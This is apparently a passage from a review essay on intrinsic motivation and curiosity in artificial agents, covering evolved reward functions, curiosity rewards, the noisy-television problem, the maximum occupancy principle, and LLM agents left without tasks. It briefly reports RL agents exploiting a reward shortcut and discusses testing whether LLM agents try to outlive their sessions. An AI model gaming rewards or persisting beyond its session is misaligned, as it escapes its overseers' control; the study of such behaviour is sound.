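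The table of rewards illustrates this well, since the same search produced the numbers for a meal and a half-open box, and the agent learns from both in the same way. But the experiment could hardly have shown a second kind of motivation, because every candidate reward function was a list of numbers for states.

The continuum also concerns ultimate explanation, or why rewards evolved, and intrinsic and extrinsic motivation could still differ clearly in mechanism. By Baldassarre's timing test, for example, neither agent is curious. The reward for opening a box never fades, however well the agent knows the box. The bird's reward for an action returns a few steps after the bird last took that action, as hunger returns after a meal.

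### Reward functions learned across lifetimes

The search over 54,000 candidates worked because each one was a short list of numbers. Later researchers replaced trial and error with gradient methods, which calculate how a small change to the reward function would affect the agent's success and then make changes that improve it. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) did this during the agent's lifetime, so its reward function was no longer fixed.

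In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) improved a reward function across many lifetimes. Every agent started with a random policy and inherited only the reward function, a neural network that received the agent's whole history as input. In one test, each life consisted of 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place for that life. The network learned to reward unvisited places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. This behavior passes Baldassarre's test for curiosity, even though the researchers hadn't programmed the network to reward novelty.

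In another test, two objects swapped values every 250 attempts. The network learned to start penalising the agent's current habit shortly before each swap, to weaken it. The learned rewards also worked for agents with different movements or a different learning method. But when nothing about the agent changed, passing on a trained policy worked better than passing on the rewards.

Once training is over, such a network still counts as a fixed reward function. But saying that a fixed reward function explains the behaviour is a much weaker claim here than it was for the boxes, because a network whose memory spans a whole life can produce almost any pattern of interest and boredom, while a reward function defined by seven numbers can produce far fewer.

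Selection could also produce exploration without rewarding it. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024), in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, built an agent from two learners. One starts each life untrained and learns from reward. The other has trained over 500,000 earlier lives and directly pushes the agent towards certain actions. In their main task, a choice between ten options with unknown payoffs, the second learner receives only the agent's past actions, not its rewards. It spread the agent's choices widely at first and then settled into a habit. When the same option was best in every life, it chose that option from the first step, like an instinct. The agent scored 87.7 on average, compared with 72.9 for a standard exploration rule, but the reported standard error of 25.9 is larger than that gap.

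Barto and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions don't account for instinctive behaviour that needs no learning. An animal might therefore play because it inherited the tendency, without being rewarded for it. A rat that works for the chance to play, however, clearly finds play rewarding.

There is less evidence that a reward function should change with age. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used four search methods to find how much to reward agents for having an effect, for novelty and for getting close to the goal at each stage of training. In one task with a key and a door, the best schedule scored 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. In a second task, only one of the four methods beat the task reward, scoring 0.902 against 0.871. The schedules all began with novelty, whereas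 infants are thought to begin with having an effect. The study didn't search for the best unchanging mixture, so it can't show that changing the rewards over time caused the improvement.

### What the search leaves open

Singh and colleagues chose which variables the reward functions could depend on. They included the state of the boxes, which let the search find a reward for opening them, and the bird's memory of its recent actions, which they expected to help. Evolution had no such list of variables. A nervous system had to be able to register "half-open box" or "not done lately" before selection could attach a reward to it, and the framework does not model how that ability arose.

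It also leaves out how evolution would reach the best reward function. An exhaustive search can pick the best of 54,000 candidates directly, but natural selection has to get there through small inherited changes, and it can get stuck if the steps in between are worse. Singh and colleagues say that their equation doesn't commit them to any particular evolutionary process. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), theories that derive reward from bodily needs have a similar gap, because they don't themselves explain why evolution gave the body those needs and set points.

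A search can also select reward functions that scored well by luck. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) retested the three best reward functions from one search method. All three scored lower than before, though three from a purely random search scored higher. The difference between 409 worms and one is far too large to be luck, but the difference between −0.01 and −0.02 in the table of rewards may be due to chance.

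Metoyer's experiment also shows how much an evolved reward function depends on the environments used in the search. The winning function rewarded agents for things like picking up objects and opening doors. It helped them on a task that the search hadn't included, but they solved it in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 when the reward was partly tailored to that task by hand. Metoyer then gave agents on one of the original tasks an extra action that let them collect the reward without doing any of these things. Their average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%. The search had included no such action, so it had never favoured reward functions that could withstand one. The drop isn't evidence that the agents aimed at the reward signal, since they could have found the shortcut by accident.

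Play also has very few drawbacks for the agent with the boxes. The agent can't starve or meet a predator, and in the first half of the step condition it has nothing more useful to do. A search over reward functions in a world like Mallpress and Špinka's would be a harder test, because a reward for play would succeed only if the benefits of play outweighed its drawbacks.

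## Game-playing agents rewarded only for curiosity

Singh and colleagues had to search through thousands of candidate reward functions to find one that made their agents explore. Engineers more often write one by hand, usually based on how well the agent can predict what it will see. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first rewards of this kind in 1991. Researchers have since trained agents to play video games using only such rewards, without rewarding them for the score.

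### Three curiosity rewards

Besides its policy, a curious agent of this kind has a model, f, which also learns. The model takes what the agent sees now, x, and the action it chooses, a, and predicts what the agent will see next, x′. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's error:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

The double bars stand for distance, and φ is a function that reduces an image to a short list of numbers. Without it, the model would have to predict every pixel, and irrelevant details could account for most of its errors. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues found that agents whose models predicted pixels did badly in every environment where they compared the methods. Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced a popular choice of φ in 2017. Their network learns to infer the agent's action from the images before and after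 it, so φ keeps mainly what the agent can affect.

Learning progress is a reward for getting better at predicting. Schmidhuber suggested this too, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later developed it for robots. A simple version appears in Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*:

r = ‖f_old(x, a) − x′‖ − ‖f_new(x, a) − x′‖

Here f_old is the model before it learns from an experience and f_new is the model afterwards.

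Random network distillation rewards novelty without predicting the future at all. It uses a network g whose random weights never change, and a second network ĝ that learns to copy g's output for the images the agent sees:

r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The copy is accurate for familiar images and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error measures how new an image is.

Suppose a door always opens onto a room with a brightness of 4. The model first predicts 0, and after each visit its prediction moves halfway towards 4.

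| Visit | Prediction | Error before learning | Error after learning | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The reward for opening the door shrinks because the agent has learned what is behind it, so the reward passes Baldassarre's timing test for curiosity. Burda and colleagues call such rewards non-stationary because they change over time, but the designer's reward function stays fixed. Its output depends on the agent's history, so an agent that already knew the room would get almost nothing for opening the door. These agents are intrinsically motivated, although the designer chose to make them curious.

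### Fifty-four environments without a score

Burda and colleagues used the prediction-error reward in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robots and two 3D mazes. In the games, the agents learned from the screen alone. The researchers recorded the score but did not use it in training.

The researchers also removed the signal that normally tells an agent when a game has ended, so the agent treated losing its last life like any other change on the screen. They did this because the signal can reveal a lot about the score. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will learn to score highly.

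Agents with Pathak's features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose φ was a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored comparably to agents trained on the score. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained in 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Some agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues mention Atlantis and Ice Hockey as examples of games where the score has little to do with exploring, or where the agent explores badly.

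In Breakout, curiosity alone can produce a high score. As the ball knocks out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times, so the agent learns to keep the ball in play. It avoids losing only because the opening screen is predictable, though an observer might conclude that it wants to score or survive. If the opening screen had been the least predictable part of the game, an agent with the same reward function would have learned to lose.

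Game designers generally show players something new when they succeed and send them back to somewhere familiar when they fail. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is why seeking novelty so often raises the score. The agents' success therefore depends partly on how games are designed. In nature, a young animal that explores carelessly can be killed by a predator instead of being sent back to somewhere familiar.

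In ordinary Pong, the opponent is a program with a fixed strategy, which might have contributed to the agent's learning. Burda and colleagues replaced it by having one curious agent control both paddles. The same agent now won and lost every point, so the score was meaningless, and they measured the length of the games instead. The games got longer as the agent learned to keep the rally going. Eventually they lasted so long that the Atari emulator broke down, changing the background colours at random and no longer responding to the controls.

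An agent rewarded only for curiosity played long rallies, presumably because a ball in play was harder to predict than the restart after a point. Young rats also seem to prolong their play fights, but two rats have to cooperate to do this, whereas a single agent moved both paddles.

### The noisy television

A well-known flaw of the prediction-error reward is that it keeps rewarding the agent for random outcomes. Suppose the agent with the door also finds a television that shows a brightness of either 0 or 4, at random, each time it presses a button. The model can do no better than predict the average, 2, so it is wrong by 2 every time and the agent gets a reward of 4. The agent gets 16 for its first visit to the room, 4 for its second and only 1 for its third. From then on the television gives more reward than the room, because the model can never get better at predicting it, so the agent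 keeps pressing the button and stops exploring.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in a maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room farthest from the start. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents learned far more slowly, though with enough training some still learned to reach the goal consistently.

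They had not noticed this problem in the games, but it can occur without real randomness. A regular event can remain unpredictable if the model is too simple or the agent can't see everything that affects it.

Belikov considers features like Pathak's an easy way to stop an agent from staring at noise, because they leave out whatever the agent can't affect. This should work for a television that changes by itself. But in the maze the agent controlled the channel, so changes on the screen helped to identify its actions and were likely to be included in the features. The television slowed down agents with these features too. Random network distillation should do better if the television has only a few channels, since the agent will learn them all. Static is harder, because it never shows exactly the same picture twice.

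Rewarding learning progress should solve the problem more generally. Once the model consistently predicts 2, watching longer doesn't improve its predictions, so the reward falls to zero and the agent leaves.

However, the simple formula doesn't quite achieve this. Suppose the model predicts 2 and the television shows 4. Learning from the picture moves the prediction towards 4, so the new model predicts that picture better than the old one did. The same happens when the television shows 0, so the agent gets a small reward every time.

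A better method compares the current model with a much older one, on experiences that neither has just learned from. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, tested a version in which the older model is a slowly updated copy of the current one. Each update moves the copy 0.05% of the way toward the current model, so it lags by roughly 2,000 updates.

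This remedy has drawbacks. The agent must store and run a second model, and somebody has to choose the lag. Too short a lag makes real improvement hard to tell from chance, while too long a lag means the agent keeps getting rewards for things it learned long ago. Learning progress also gives the agent no reward for events it can't yet begin to predict, so it may abandon a difficult activity even though more practice would have led to progress.

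Rewarding an agent for information about the current state of the world has a similar problem. Belikov gives the example of a fair die. The agent learns from each throw which of six equally likely outcomes occurred, a gain of ln 6, or about 1.8 nats of information. It could therefore throw the die forever, even after it has nothing left to learn about how the die behaves. Belikov calls this kind of failure "camping on a toy".

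Engineers often rescale rewards to keep learning stable, but this can also make a failure hard to notice. Belikov warns that if the scale depends only on the latest batch of experience, the agent keeps getting large rewards for small differences between nearly identical episodes, even as it explores less and less.

Belikov suspects that no change to the agent will stop it from lingering on toys, and suggests changing the environment instead. People who love video games still stop to eat. In the experiment, every action would use energy, and an agent low on energy would move weakly and erratically. Food would restore energy but bring no direct reward. The environment would also contain toys, noisy televisions and prey, and Belikov would measure how long agents spent on the toys with and without the effects of low energy.

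This is still only a plan. The argument for it also works best for agents rewarded for controlling what happens next, since they lose control when they tire. An agent rewarded for prediction error might instead let its energy run down, because its movements would then become erratic and harder to predict.

### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

A game's score depends heavily on how the game was designed, so it is a poor measure of what curiosity is good for. Keller and colleagues instead measured how well exploration prepared an agent for later tasks. They compared 24 intrinsic rewards. Nine were curiosity rewards, including the three described above. Four were entropy rewards, which favour states the agent has rarely visited. The other eleven were competency rewards, which favour behaviour with reliably distinguishable outcomes.

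Each agent used its experience to build a world model, a network that predicts the consequences of actions well enough for a policy to practise inside it. The exploring policy received only the intrinsic reward. A separate policy then learned the tasks entirely inside the world model.

In 25 tasks that involved moving simulated bodies, many of the rewards produced agents that performed as well as one trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best agent reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score after five million steps of exploration.

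The researchers also let the agents practise Craftax itself for 500,000 steps. The best result came from Never Give Up, a reward that multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares a state with other recent states, and the other uses random network distillation to compare it with everything the agent has seen. The agent trained with this reward scored 15.8, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same practice and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

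This comparison leaves out the five million steps of exploration. With those steps included, the curious agent needed 5.5 million steps to get as far as the other agent would in 3.1 million. Curiosity was therefore slower for a single task known in advance. It could still be useful if the same exploration helped with several tasks, or if it took place before anybody knew what the task would be, as in the forager's childhood, when there was no food.

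Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity rewards are the strongest family overall. On a rank-based scale from 0 to 100, the best four curiosity rewards averaged 83, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. But the comparison favours curiosity, because they used the same results to pick the best four of nine curiosity rewards, while the entropy family had only four. In a separate average over nine tests of later learning, an entropy reward called Proto-RL gained 25.8%, slightly more than Never Give Up at 23.8%.

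More elaborate rewards weren't reliably better. In those nine tests, plain prediction error gained 17.7%, while a version with Pathak's features gained 12.8%. The world model already provided compact features, so the extra ones may have added little.

### A robot that sets its own tasks

The agents described so far get a reward after they act. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that uses a similar idea to decide what to try. A language model generates several possible tasks based on the scene, such as lifting a box or closing a drawer. A formula scores the tasks, and other language-model agents write code for the robot to carry out the one with the highest score. When the code works, the system saves the useful parts as skills, but it doesn't adjust the language model itself.

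The score is the product of novelty and difficulty. Novelty falls as the robot makes more attempts at the same combination of object and skill. The other factor is

F = 4p(1 − p)

where p is a cautious estimate of how often the necessary skills succeed. F is 1 when p is one half, and 0 when success is either certain or impossible.

In one round, five suggestions reached the scoring stage, and the system rejected one because the robot's setup didn't support it. The other four were equally novel. Opening and closing a drawer each had a p of 0.9, which gives an F of 0.36. Putting a cloth in the drawer had a p of 0.05, for an F of 0.19. Lifting a tissue box relied on a skill that had worked five times out of 12. The cautious estimate of p was 0.193, which gave an F of 0.62, the highest of the four, so the robot tried to lift the box. It failed four times, and the system then proposed a new skill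 for centring its grip.

Because the estimate is cautious, the robot favours practising skills it is already fairly good at over skills that work half the time, at least until it has more evidence. After 12 attempts, for example, F is highest for a skill that has worked about nine times.

Zhang and colleagues let the robot play for 50 rounds, then measured its success rate on 60 simulated tasks it had not practised, using the skills from play. They compared this with no play and with randomly chosen play tasks. They also compared a single code-writing agent with the full team, which plans, checks its work and retries.

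| System at test time | No play | Random play tasks | Play tasks chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full team | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Play and the full team together raised success by about 21 points, but the team without play raised it by 13. Choosing the tasks by score rather than at random added 7.6 points for the single agent and 6 for the team. The 6-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors, even if we treat all 300 trials in each condition as independent. On a real robot, skills from simulated play raised successes from 24 to 31 out of 80, which could easily be chance.

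This system sets its own goals in a fuller sense than the game-playing agents do, because it states each goal in words before acting on it. But Zhang and colleagues told the language model to be exploratory, and they wrote the formula that chooses among the goals. If they had used p instead of 4p(1 − p), the robot would have played with the drawer rather than the tissue box.

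## Agents that seek variety of action instead of reward

The simulated forager was rewarded for opening empty boxes because that reward led to more meals later. Most explanations of exploration likewise treat food and survival as the purpose and exploring as a means. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) propose instead that varied activity is the objective of behaviour, and that an animal eats so that it can stay active. They cite rats that would rather explore a maze than stay in a home cage with free food, and zebrafish that keep swimming even though every place is about as good as any other.

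They also argue that an animal with several competing drives needs a mechanism to choose between them, then another to determine how the first one chooses, and so on. Any single overall objective would end this regress, including survival or a weighted sum of rewards, so the argument doesn't favour variety.

### How to measure variety

The theory they favour is the maximum occupancy principle, which Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, worked out mathematically. It measures variety by entropy. If an agent takes each available action a with probability π(a), the entropy of its choice is

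H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

where Σ means the sum over all the actions. Four equally likely actions give ln 4, or 1.386. If the agent takes one action 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the entropy is only 0.17, and if it has a single option, the entropy is 0.

The agent tries to maximise

V(s) = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ(α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))]

The sum now runs over future steps t, and γ is the discount factor. The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's action is in its current state. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted, and it is zero if every action has only one possible result. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. In most of the simulations α was 1 and β was 0, so only variety of action counted.

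Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of variety that meets a few conditions. Rarer steps must count for more, the measure must be smooth, and the variety of a two-step path must be the sum of the variety of its steps. The last condition leads to the logarithm, because a path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums. The proof concerns how to measure variety and gives no reason to think that animals maximise it.

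### Why the agent eats

Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent lives in a room where it has four equally good actions at every step. The room yields 1.386 per step, so an endless life there is worth 1.386/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9. But the agent will starve after five steps unless it eats, and a dead agent can only stay where it is, which yields nothing. If it stays in the room, it gets

1.386 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) ≈ 5.7

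The food is at the end of a corridor that takes three steps and offers no choices. If the agent goes there and then lives on in a room like the first, it gets

0.9³ × 13.86 ≈ 10.1

The agent therefore goes to eat, although nothing rewards it for eating. The example assumes that the agent never needs a second meal and that every action has a definite result.

The best policy is still partly random. It picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to γ times the value of the state that action leads to. An agent that had to commit to one of these two futures would choose the corridor about 98% of the time.

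A reward of 1 for every step alive would also send an agent down the corridor, since a long life would be worth 10 and a short one 4.1. The two agents differ after the meal, when the one rewarded for staying alive has no reason to do more than repeat a single safe action.

### What the simulated agents did

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared the two kinds of agent in several simulated worlds. They usually made the survival agent act at random some of the time, and set the rate so that both agents lived about equally long.

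One world was a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. Agents used one unit of energy per step and could store up to 100 units. The variety-seeking agent entered all four rooms and, unless the meals were small, visited every square. When its energy ran low, it went to the food with little or no randomness. The survival agent lingered near one food source, even though it moved at random on 45% of its steps.

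In another world, a cat chased the agent, a mouse. The arena had a safe home for the mouse, a wall in the middle and food in one corner. The variety-seeking mouse often lured the cat round the wall and then ate. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas up to 90% of the survival agent's circuits were clockwise. In a third simulation, the agent had to stop a pole on a moving cart from tipping more than 36 degrees. The survival agent kept the pole nearly upright, while the variety-seeking agent swung it from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without reward for doing so.

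These results show that seeking variety can produce lively behaviour that also keeps an agent alive. They leave open whether ordinary rewards could do the same, because the survival agent got no extra reward for moving about. The bird in the corridors, which was rewarded for actions it hadn't taken recently, also patrolled its whole world.

Changing β changes what the agent seeks. In one simulation, the agent could use a lever to open or close a fence that confined a pet. With β at 0, the fence was open about half the time, because using the lever was one more action available to the agent. With β at 1, the agent left the fence open nearly all the time, because a free pet made the next state less predictable. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would also have left the fence open for a randomly bouncing ball.

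A positive β also attracted agents to a room where every action had a random result, much as the noisy television attracted curious agents. Agents with a longer horizon spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food from it.

### Empowerment and information gain

Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced a related objective, empowerment, in 2005. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have on what it later observes. For a single step, it is

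C(s) = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H(S′) is the entropy of the next state, and H(S′ | A) is the entropy that remains once we know the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. According to *Empowerment* (2013), the agent uses the distribution that gives the maximum only to score the state, not to choose its actions. It then moves towards states with high scores.

The differences are easiest to see in three rooms, each with four actions. In the first room, each action leads to a different place. In the second, all four lead to the same place. In the third, every action leads to one of four places at random.

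| What the agent seeks | Different places | Same place | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of action (β = 0) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Variety of action and state (β = 1) | 1.386 | 1.386 | 2.773 |
| Empowerment | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Information about how the room works, once the agent knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second room shows a weakness of the maximum occupancy principle. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of 100 actions that all have the same effect and so provide no empowerment. An agent that seeks variety of action would value them at ln 100, or 4.6 per step, more than three times as much as four actions that lead to different places.

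An agent that seeks variety has a reason to stay active even in a world it knows completely, unlike one that seeks information. Empowerment gives agents a reason to be in certain places but little reason to vary what they do there. In the four rooms, an empowerment agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food. This may be partly because it looked only five steps ahead. Looking further quickly becomes impractical, since five actions allow 3,125 sequences of five steps but almost ten million of ten.

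### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) stresses that surprise here is a quantity, −ln p, and not a feeling. In this formula, p is the probability of the observation for that kind of organism, so being out of water is very surprising for a fish. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise that an organism can calculate more easily than surprise itself.

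The best-known objection to the idea that animals act to avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston and other defenders of the idea reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. An animal that expects to be fed and to move about will soon find the dark room very surprising.

This reply works for a bare room, but Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a room with food, water and shelter. Hunger can't drive the animal out of that room, so the reply works only if the animal already expects to explore, and exploration is the behaviour the theory was supposed to explain.

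A second reply comes from active inference, the version of the theory that deals with choosing actions. Its agents avoid both states they don't prefer and places where they can learn little from their observations. A dark room is such a place, so they have a reason to leave it as long as they have more to find out.

In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) compared the theories in a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners. The food came and went, and an agent had to stand on a source to tell whether it had any. The active inference agent had no preference between squares but strongly preferred not to run out of energy. When it nearly always took the action it rated best, it spent 99.8% of its time on one food source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. When it chose much more randomly, it used both sources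 but survived for an average of only 539 steps.

The active inference agent made 3.8 trips between the sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the variety-seeking agent, at a setting where it lived about as long. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote point out that food was the only thing to be uncertain about in this grid. They expect active inference agents to explore more in richer worlds, which the experiment doesn't test.

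The result also depends on the penalty the researchers set for the active inference agent's death. With no penalty, some agents did better by starving. With a penalty of 1,382 on their scale, which matched the preference they had already given the agent, it lived long but hardly varied its behaviour. They chose a penalty of 100 because the agent then both survived and explored.

The variety-seeking agent needs no such number, since death leaves it with only one action and so no entropy. But this depends on how the objective counts actions. The preprint of the original study, *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), describes a second agent that tries to choose as evenly as possible among whatever actions it has. A dead agent does this perfectly with its one action, so this second agent has no reason to avoid death and soon dies.

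### Is this still a reward function?

The reward functions of the forager and the bird depended on the agent's action and state. Under the maximum occupancy principle with β = 0, the reward for an action is −ln π(a | s), which depends on how likely the agent was to take that action in that state. An agent that turns left half the time gets a reward of 0.69 for turning left, while one that turns left 99% of the time gets only 0.01.

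An ordinary reward function can't reproduce this preference for variety. If an agent can see the full state of its world, some policy without any randomness is at least as good as every other policy. When two actions are equally good, for instance, always taking the first is no worse than mixing them, whereas an agent that seeks variety does better by mixing them.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's policy and extrinsic if it doesn't. This adds a fourth meaning to the three that "intrinsic" already had. By this definition, the bird's reward for actions it hadn't taken recently is extrinsic, because it depends on what the bird did, not on how likely the bird was to do it. Their claim that a fixed extrinsic reward can't model intrinsic motivation is therefore largely true by definition.

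Under the maximum occupancy principle, the reward changes with the policy, but the rule that produces it stays the same throughout the agent's life. Curiosity rewards also follow a fixed rule, though their values depend on the agent's predictions. The principle counts as a fixed reward function if such a function can take the agent's own action probabilities as an input. A theorist still has to choose α, β and γ, and decide what counts as an action. In the preprint, giving the agent nine actions everywhere, even next to walls, changed how it moved around the four rooms.

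### What would count against it in animals

The principle predicts that animals keep varying their behaviour after they have learned a task. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues cite mice that still make random choices in simple tasks after long training, and male songbirds whose songs vary more when they sing alone than when they court a female. The songbirds are the better evidence because they can evidently sing more consistently when courting, although their songs might vary more when they are alone because they are practising.

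A better test would leave the animal nothing to learn. Suppose a well-fed rat thoroughly knows two enclosures, one with a single tunnel to the nest and the other with six identical tunnels to it. An agent that seeks variety of action should keep preferring the enclosure with six tunnels. One that seeks empowerment should have no preference, because all the tunnels lead to the same place, and a curious one should lose interest. If rats showed no lasting preference, that would count against the principle, though its defenders could say that a rat treats the six tunnels as one action.

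Moreno-Bote and colleagues suggest that the dopamine bursts in Markowitz and colleagues' mice might signal how unlikely a movement was, as −ln π does. If so, the same movement should come with a larger burst in situations where the mouse rarely makes it.

Habits are harder to explain with this principle. People often drive to work the same way when another route would be just as good. Moreno-Bote and colleagues allow for habits that avoid risk, and they include thoughts among the paths that an agent can vary. A driver on a familiar road might therefore make up for the lack of variety by daydreaming. This could be true, but it makes the principle very difficult to refute, because even an animal that is doing nothing might be varying its thoughts.

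They explain fatigue and muscle pain as warnings that keep an animal from damaging its body and give it a reason to rest. In the four-room simulation, however, standing still used as much energy as moving.

The paper doesn't discuss sleep. Under its objective, sleep could count, like the corridor, as a stretch without choices that leads to more of them later. Whether sleep is worthwhile then depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose each step is a minute and an animal must either sleep for eight hours without a break or stay awake until it dies. With a γ of 0.99, the value in the four-room simulation, it should sleep only if staying awake would kill it in less than a minute. With a γ of 0.9999, that limit rises to about three weeks. The principle doesn't specify which value an animal has.

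Parental care may be the hardest case. A bird that sits on its eggs for weeks gives up food and variety without making its own future more varied. A defender could count the chicks' movements as part of the parent's future, as the simulation with the fence did for the pet. The defender would then have to explain why the bird cares less about the movements of its neighbour's chicks.

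## Language models told to do what they want

Almost all the artificial agents described so far had a quantity to maximise, which a researcher had written down or found by search. A language model has no such quantity while it is in use. Its developers first train it to predict human writing, then train it further, partly with rewards, to follow instructions and finish tasks. Its parameters are then fixed. Its behaviour without a task depends on that training and on the text it receives, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

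Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six leading models no task and recorded what they did. In each cycle, the model wrote, used its tools and finished with a note to itself, and the software immediately started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The model could store and search notes and write to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

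| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy of its own nature | Messages to the operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| All models | 7 | 4 | 7 | |

In one project, o3 started with the scent trails that ants lay to guide each other to food. It proposed adding a "negative" scent to steer searchers away from bad routes, turned this into an algorithm and worked out when it would be stable. It then wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run it. In the last cycle, it checked the code by hand, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

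Gemini experimented on itself by predicting that its first action in the next cycle would be to write to the operator about predictability, but it read its notes first. It then made the prediction easier, guessing only whether it would start with its notes or with a message.

One Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to its own identity. It then moved on to Gödel's theorems. When the operator questioned the connection, the agent conceded that it was drawn more to attractive analogies than to rigorous ones. It ended by arguing that their exchange meant more because it was finite.

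No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to keep running after its session, but this doesn't rule out such behaviour. If agents did one of these things in 15% of runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of not seeing it in 18 independent runs.

### How much came from the set-up

In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, slides for a March 2026 talk, Szeider (2026) described the experiment as having no task, goal or audience, so that "whatever emerges comes from the model". I don't think the design supports this conclusion, because several of its features could have produced parts of the result.

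The agents had no way to stop. A mouse in an empty arena can sit still, but whenever one of these agents finished a reply, the software started it again. We therefore can't conclude anything about the agents from the fact that they stayed active. If they could end the run, researchers could count how many continued, which might indicate how many wanted to.

The instructions also favoured particular activities. Szeider told each agent that it had no task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose "proactively" what to explore. Most of the remaining text described the agent's own cycles, memory and private notes, so an agent looking there for a subject would mainly find information about itself. Changing these sentences one at a time would show which ones affect what the agents do. One version could leave out exploration, another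 could state that doing nothing is fine, and a third could describe the same memory as an ordinary notebook.

The agents had only notes and messages as tools, so they could do little except write, and unsurprisingly all three patterns are kinds of writing. They also had no obvious way to keep themselves running, so we can't learn much from the fact that none tried. We can learn a bit more from the fact that none requested more capabilities, because they could have asked the operator. To find out how the tools affect what agents do, an experimenter could let them run code, or give them a place to move around in, like the simulated island where other researchers left coding agents for thirty hours.

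The operator may also have influenced what the models studied. When Gemini asked about its purpose, the operator explained that the experiment was about what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it. The operator later gave it examples of emergence and mentioned the dispute over emergence in AI, and Gemini applied the idea to itself. The three models that wrote to the operator most were also the three that studied only themselves. The conversation may have made them philosophical, or agents that are already philosophical may be more likely to write to an operator. Having the operator send the same bland reply to every message would distinguish these explanations.

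None of this explains why the models differed, since they all had the same instructions and tools. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, assigning the 18 labels at random would give three or more models the same label on all three runs only about 1% of the time. This is decent evidence of a real difference between models, but there are some reservations. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, at or near zero, so three runs of one model are not quite three independent samples. A low temperature doesn't force the runs to match, though, since Grok ran at zero and still produced all three patterns. The models also had different limits on the length of their replies. Sorting the runs involved judgement too, and Grok's "project", a simulation of emotions, could arguably have been put in another category.

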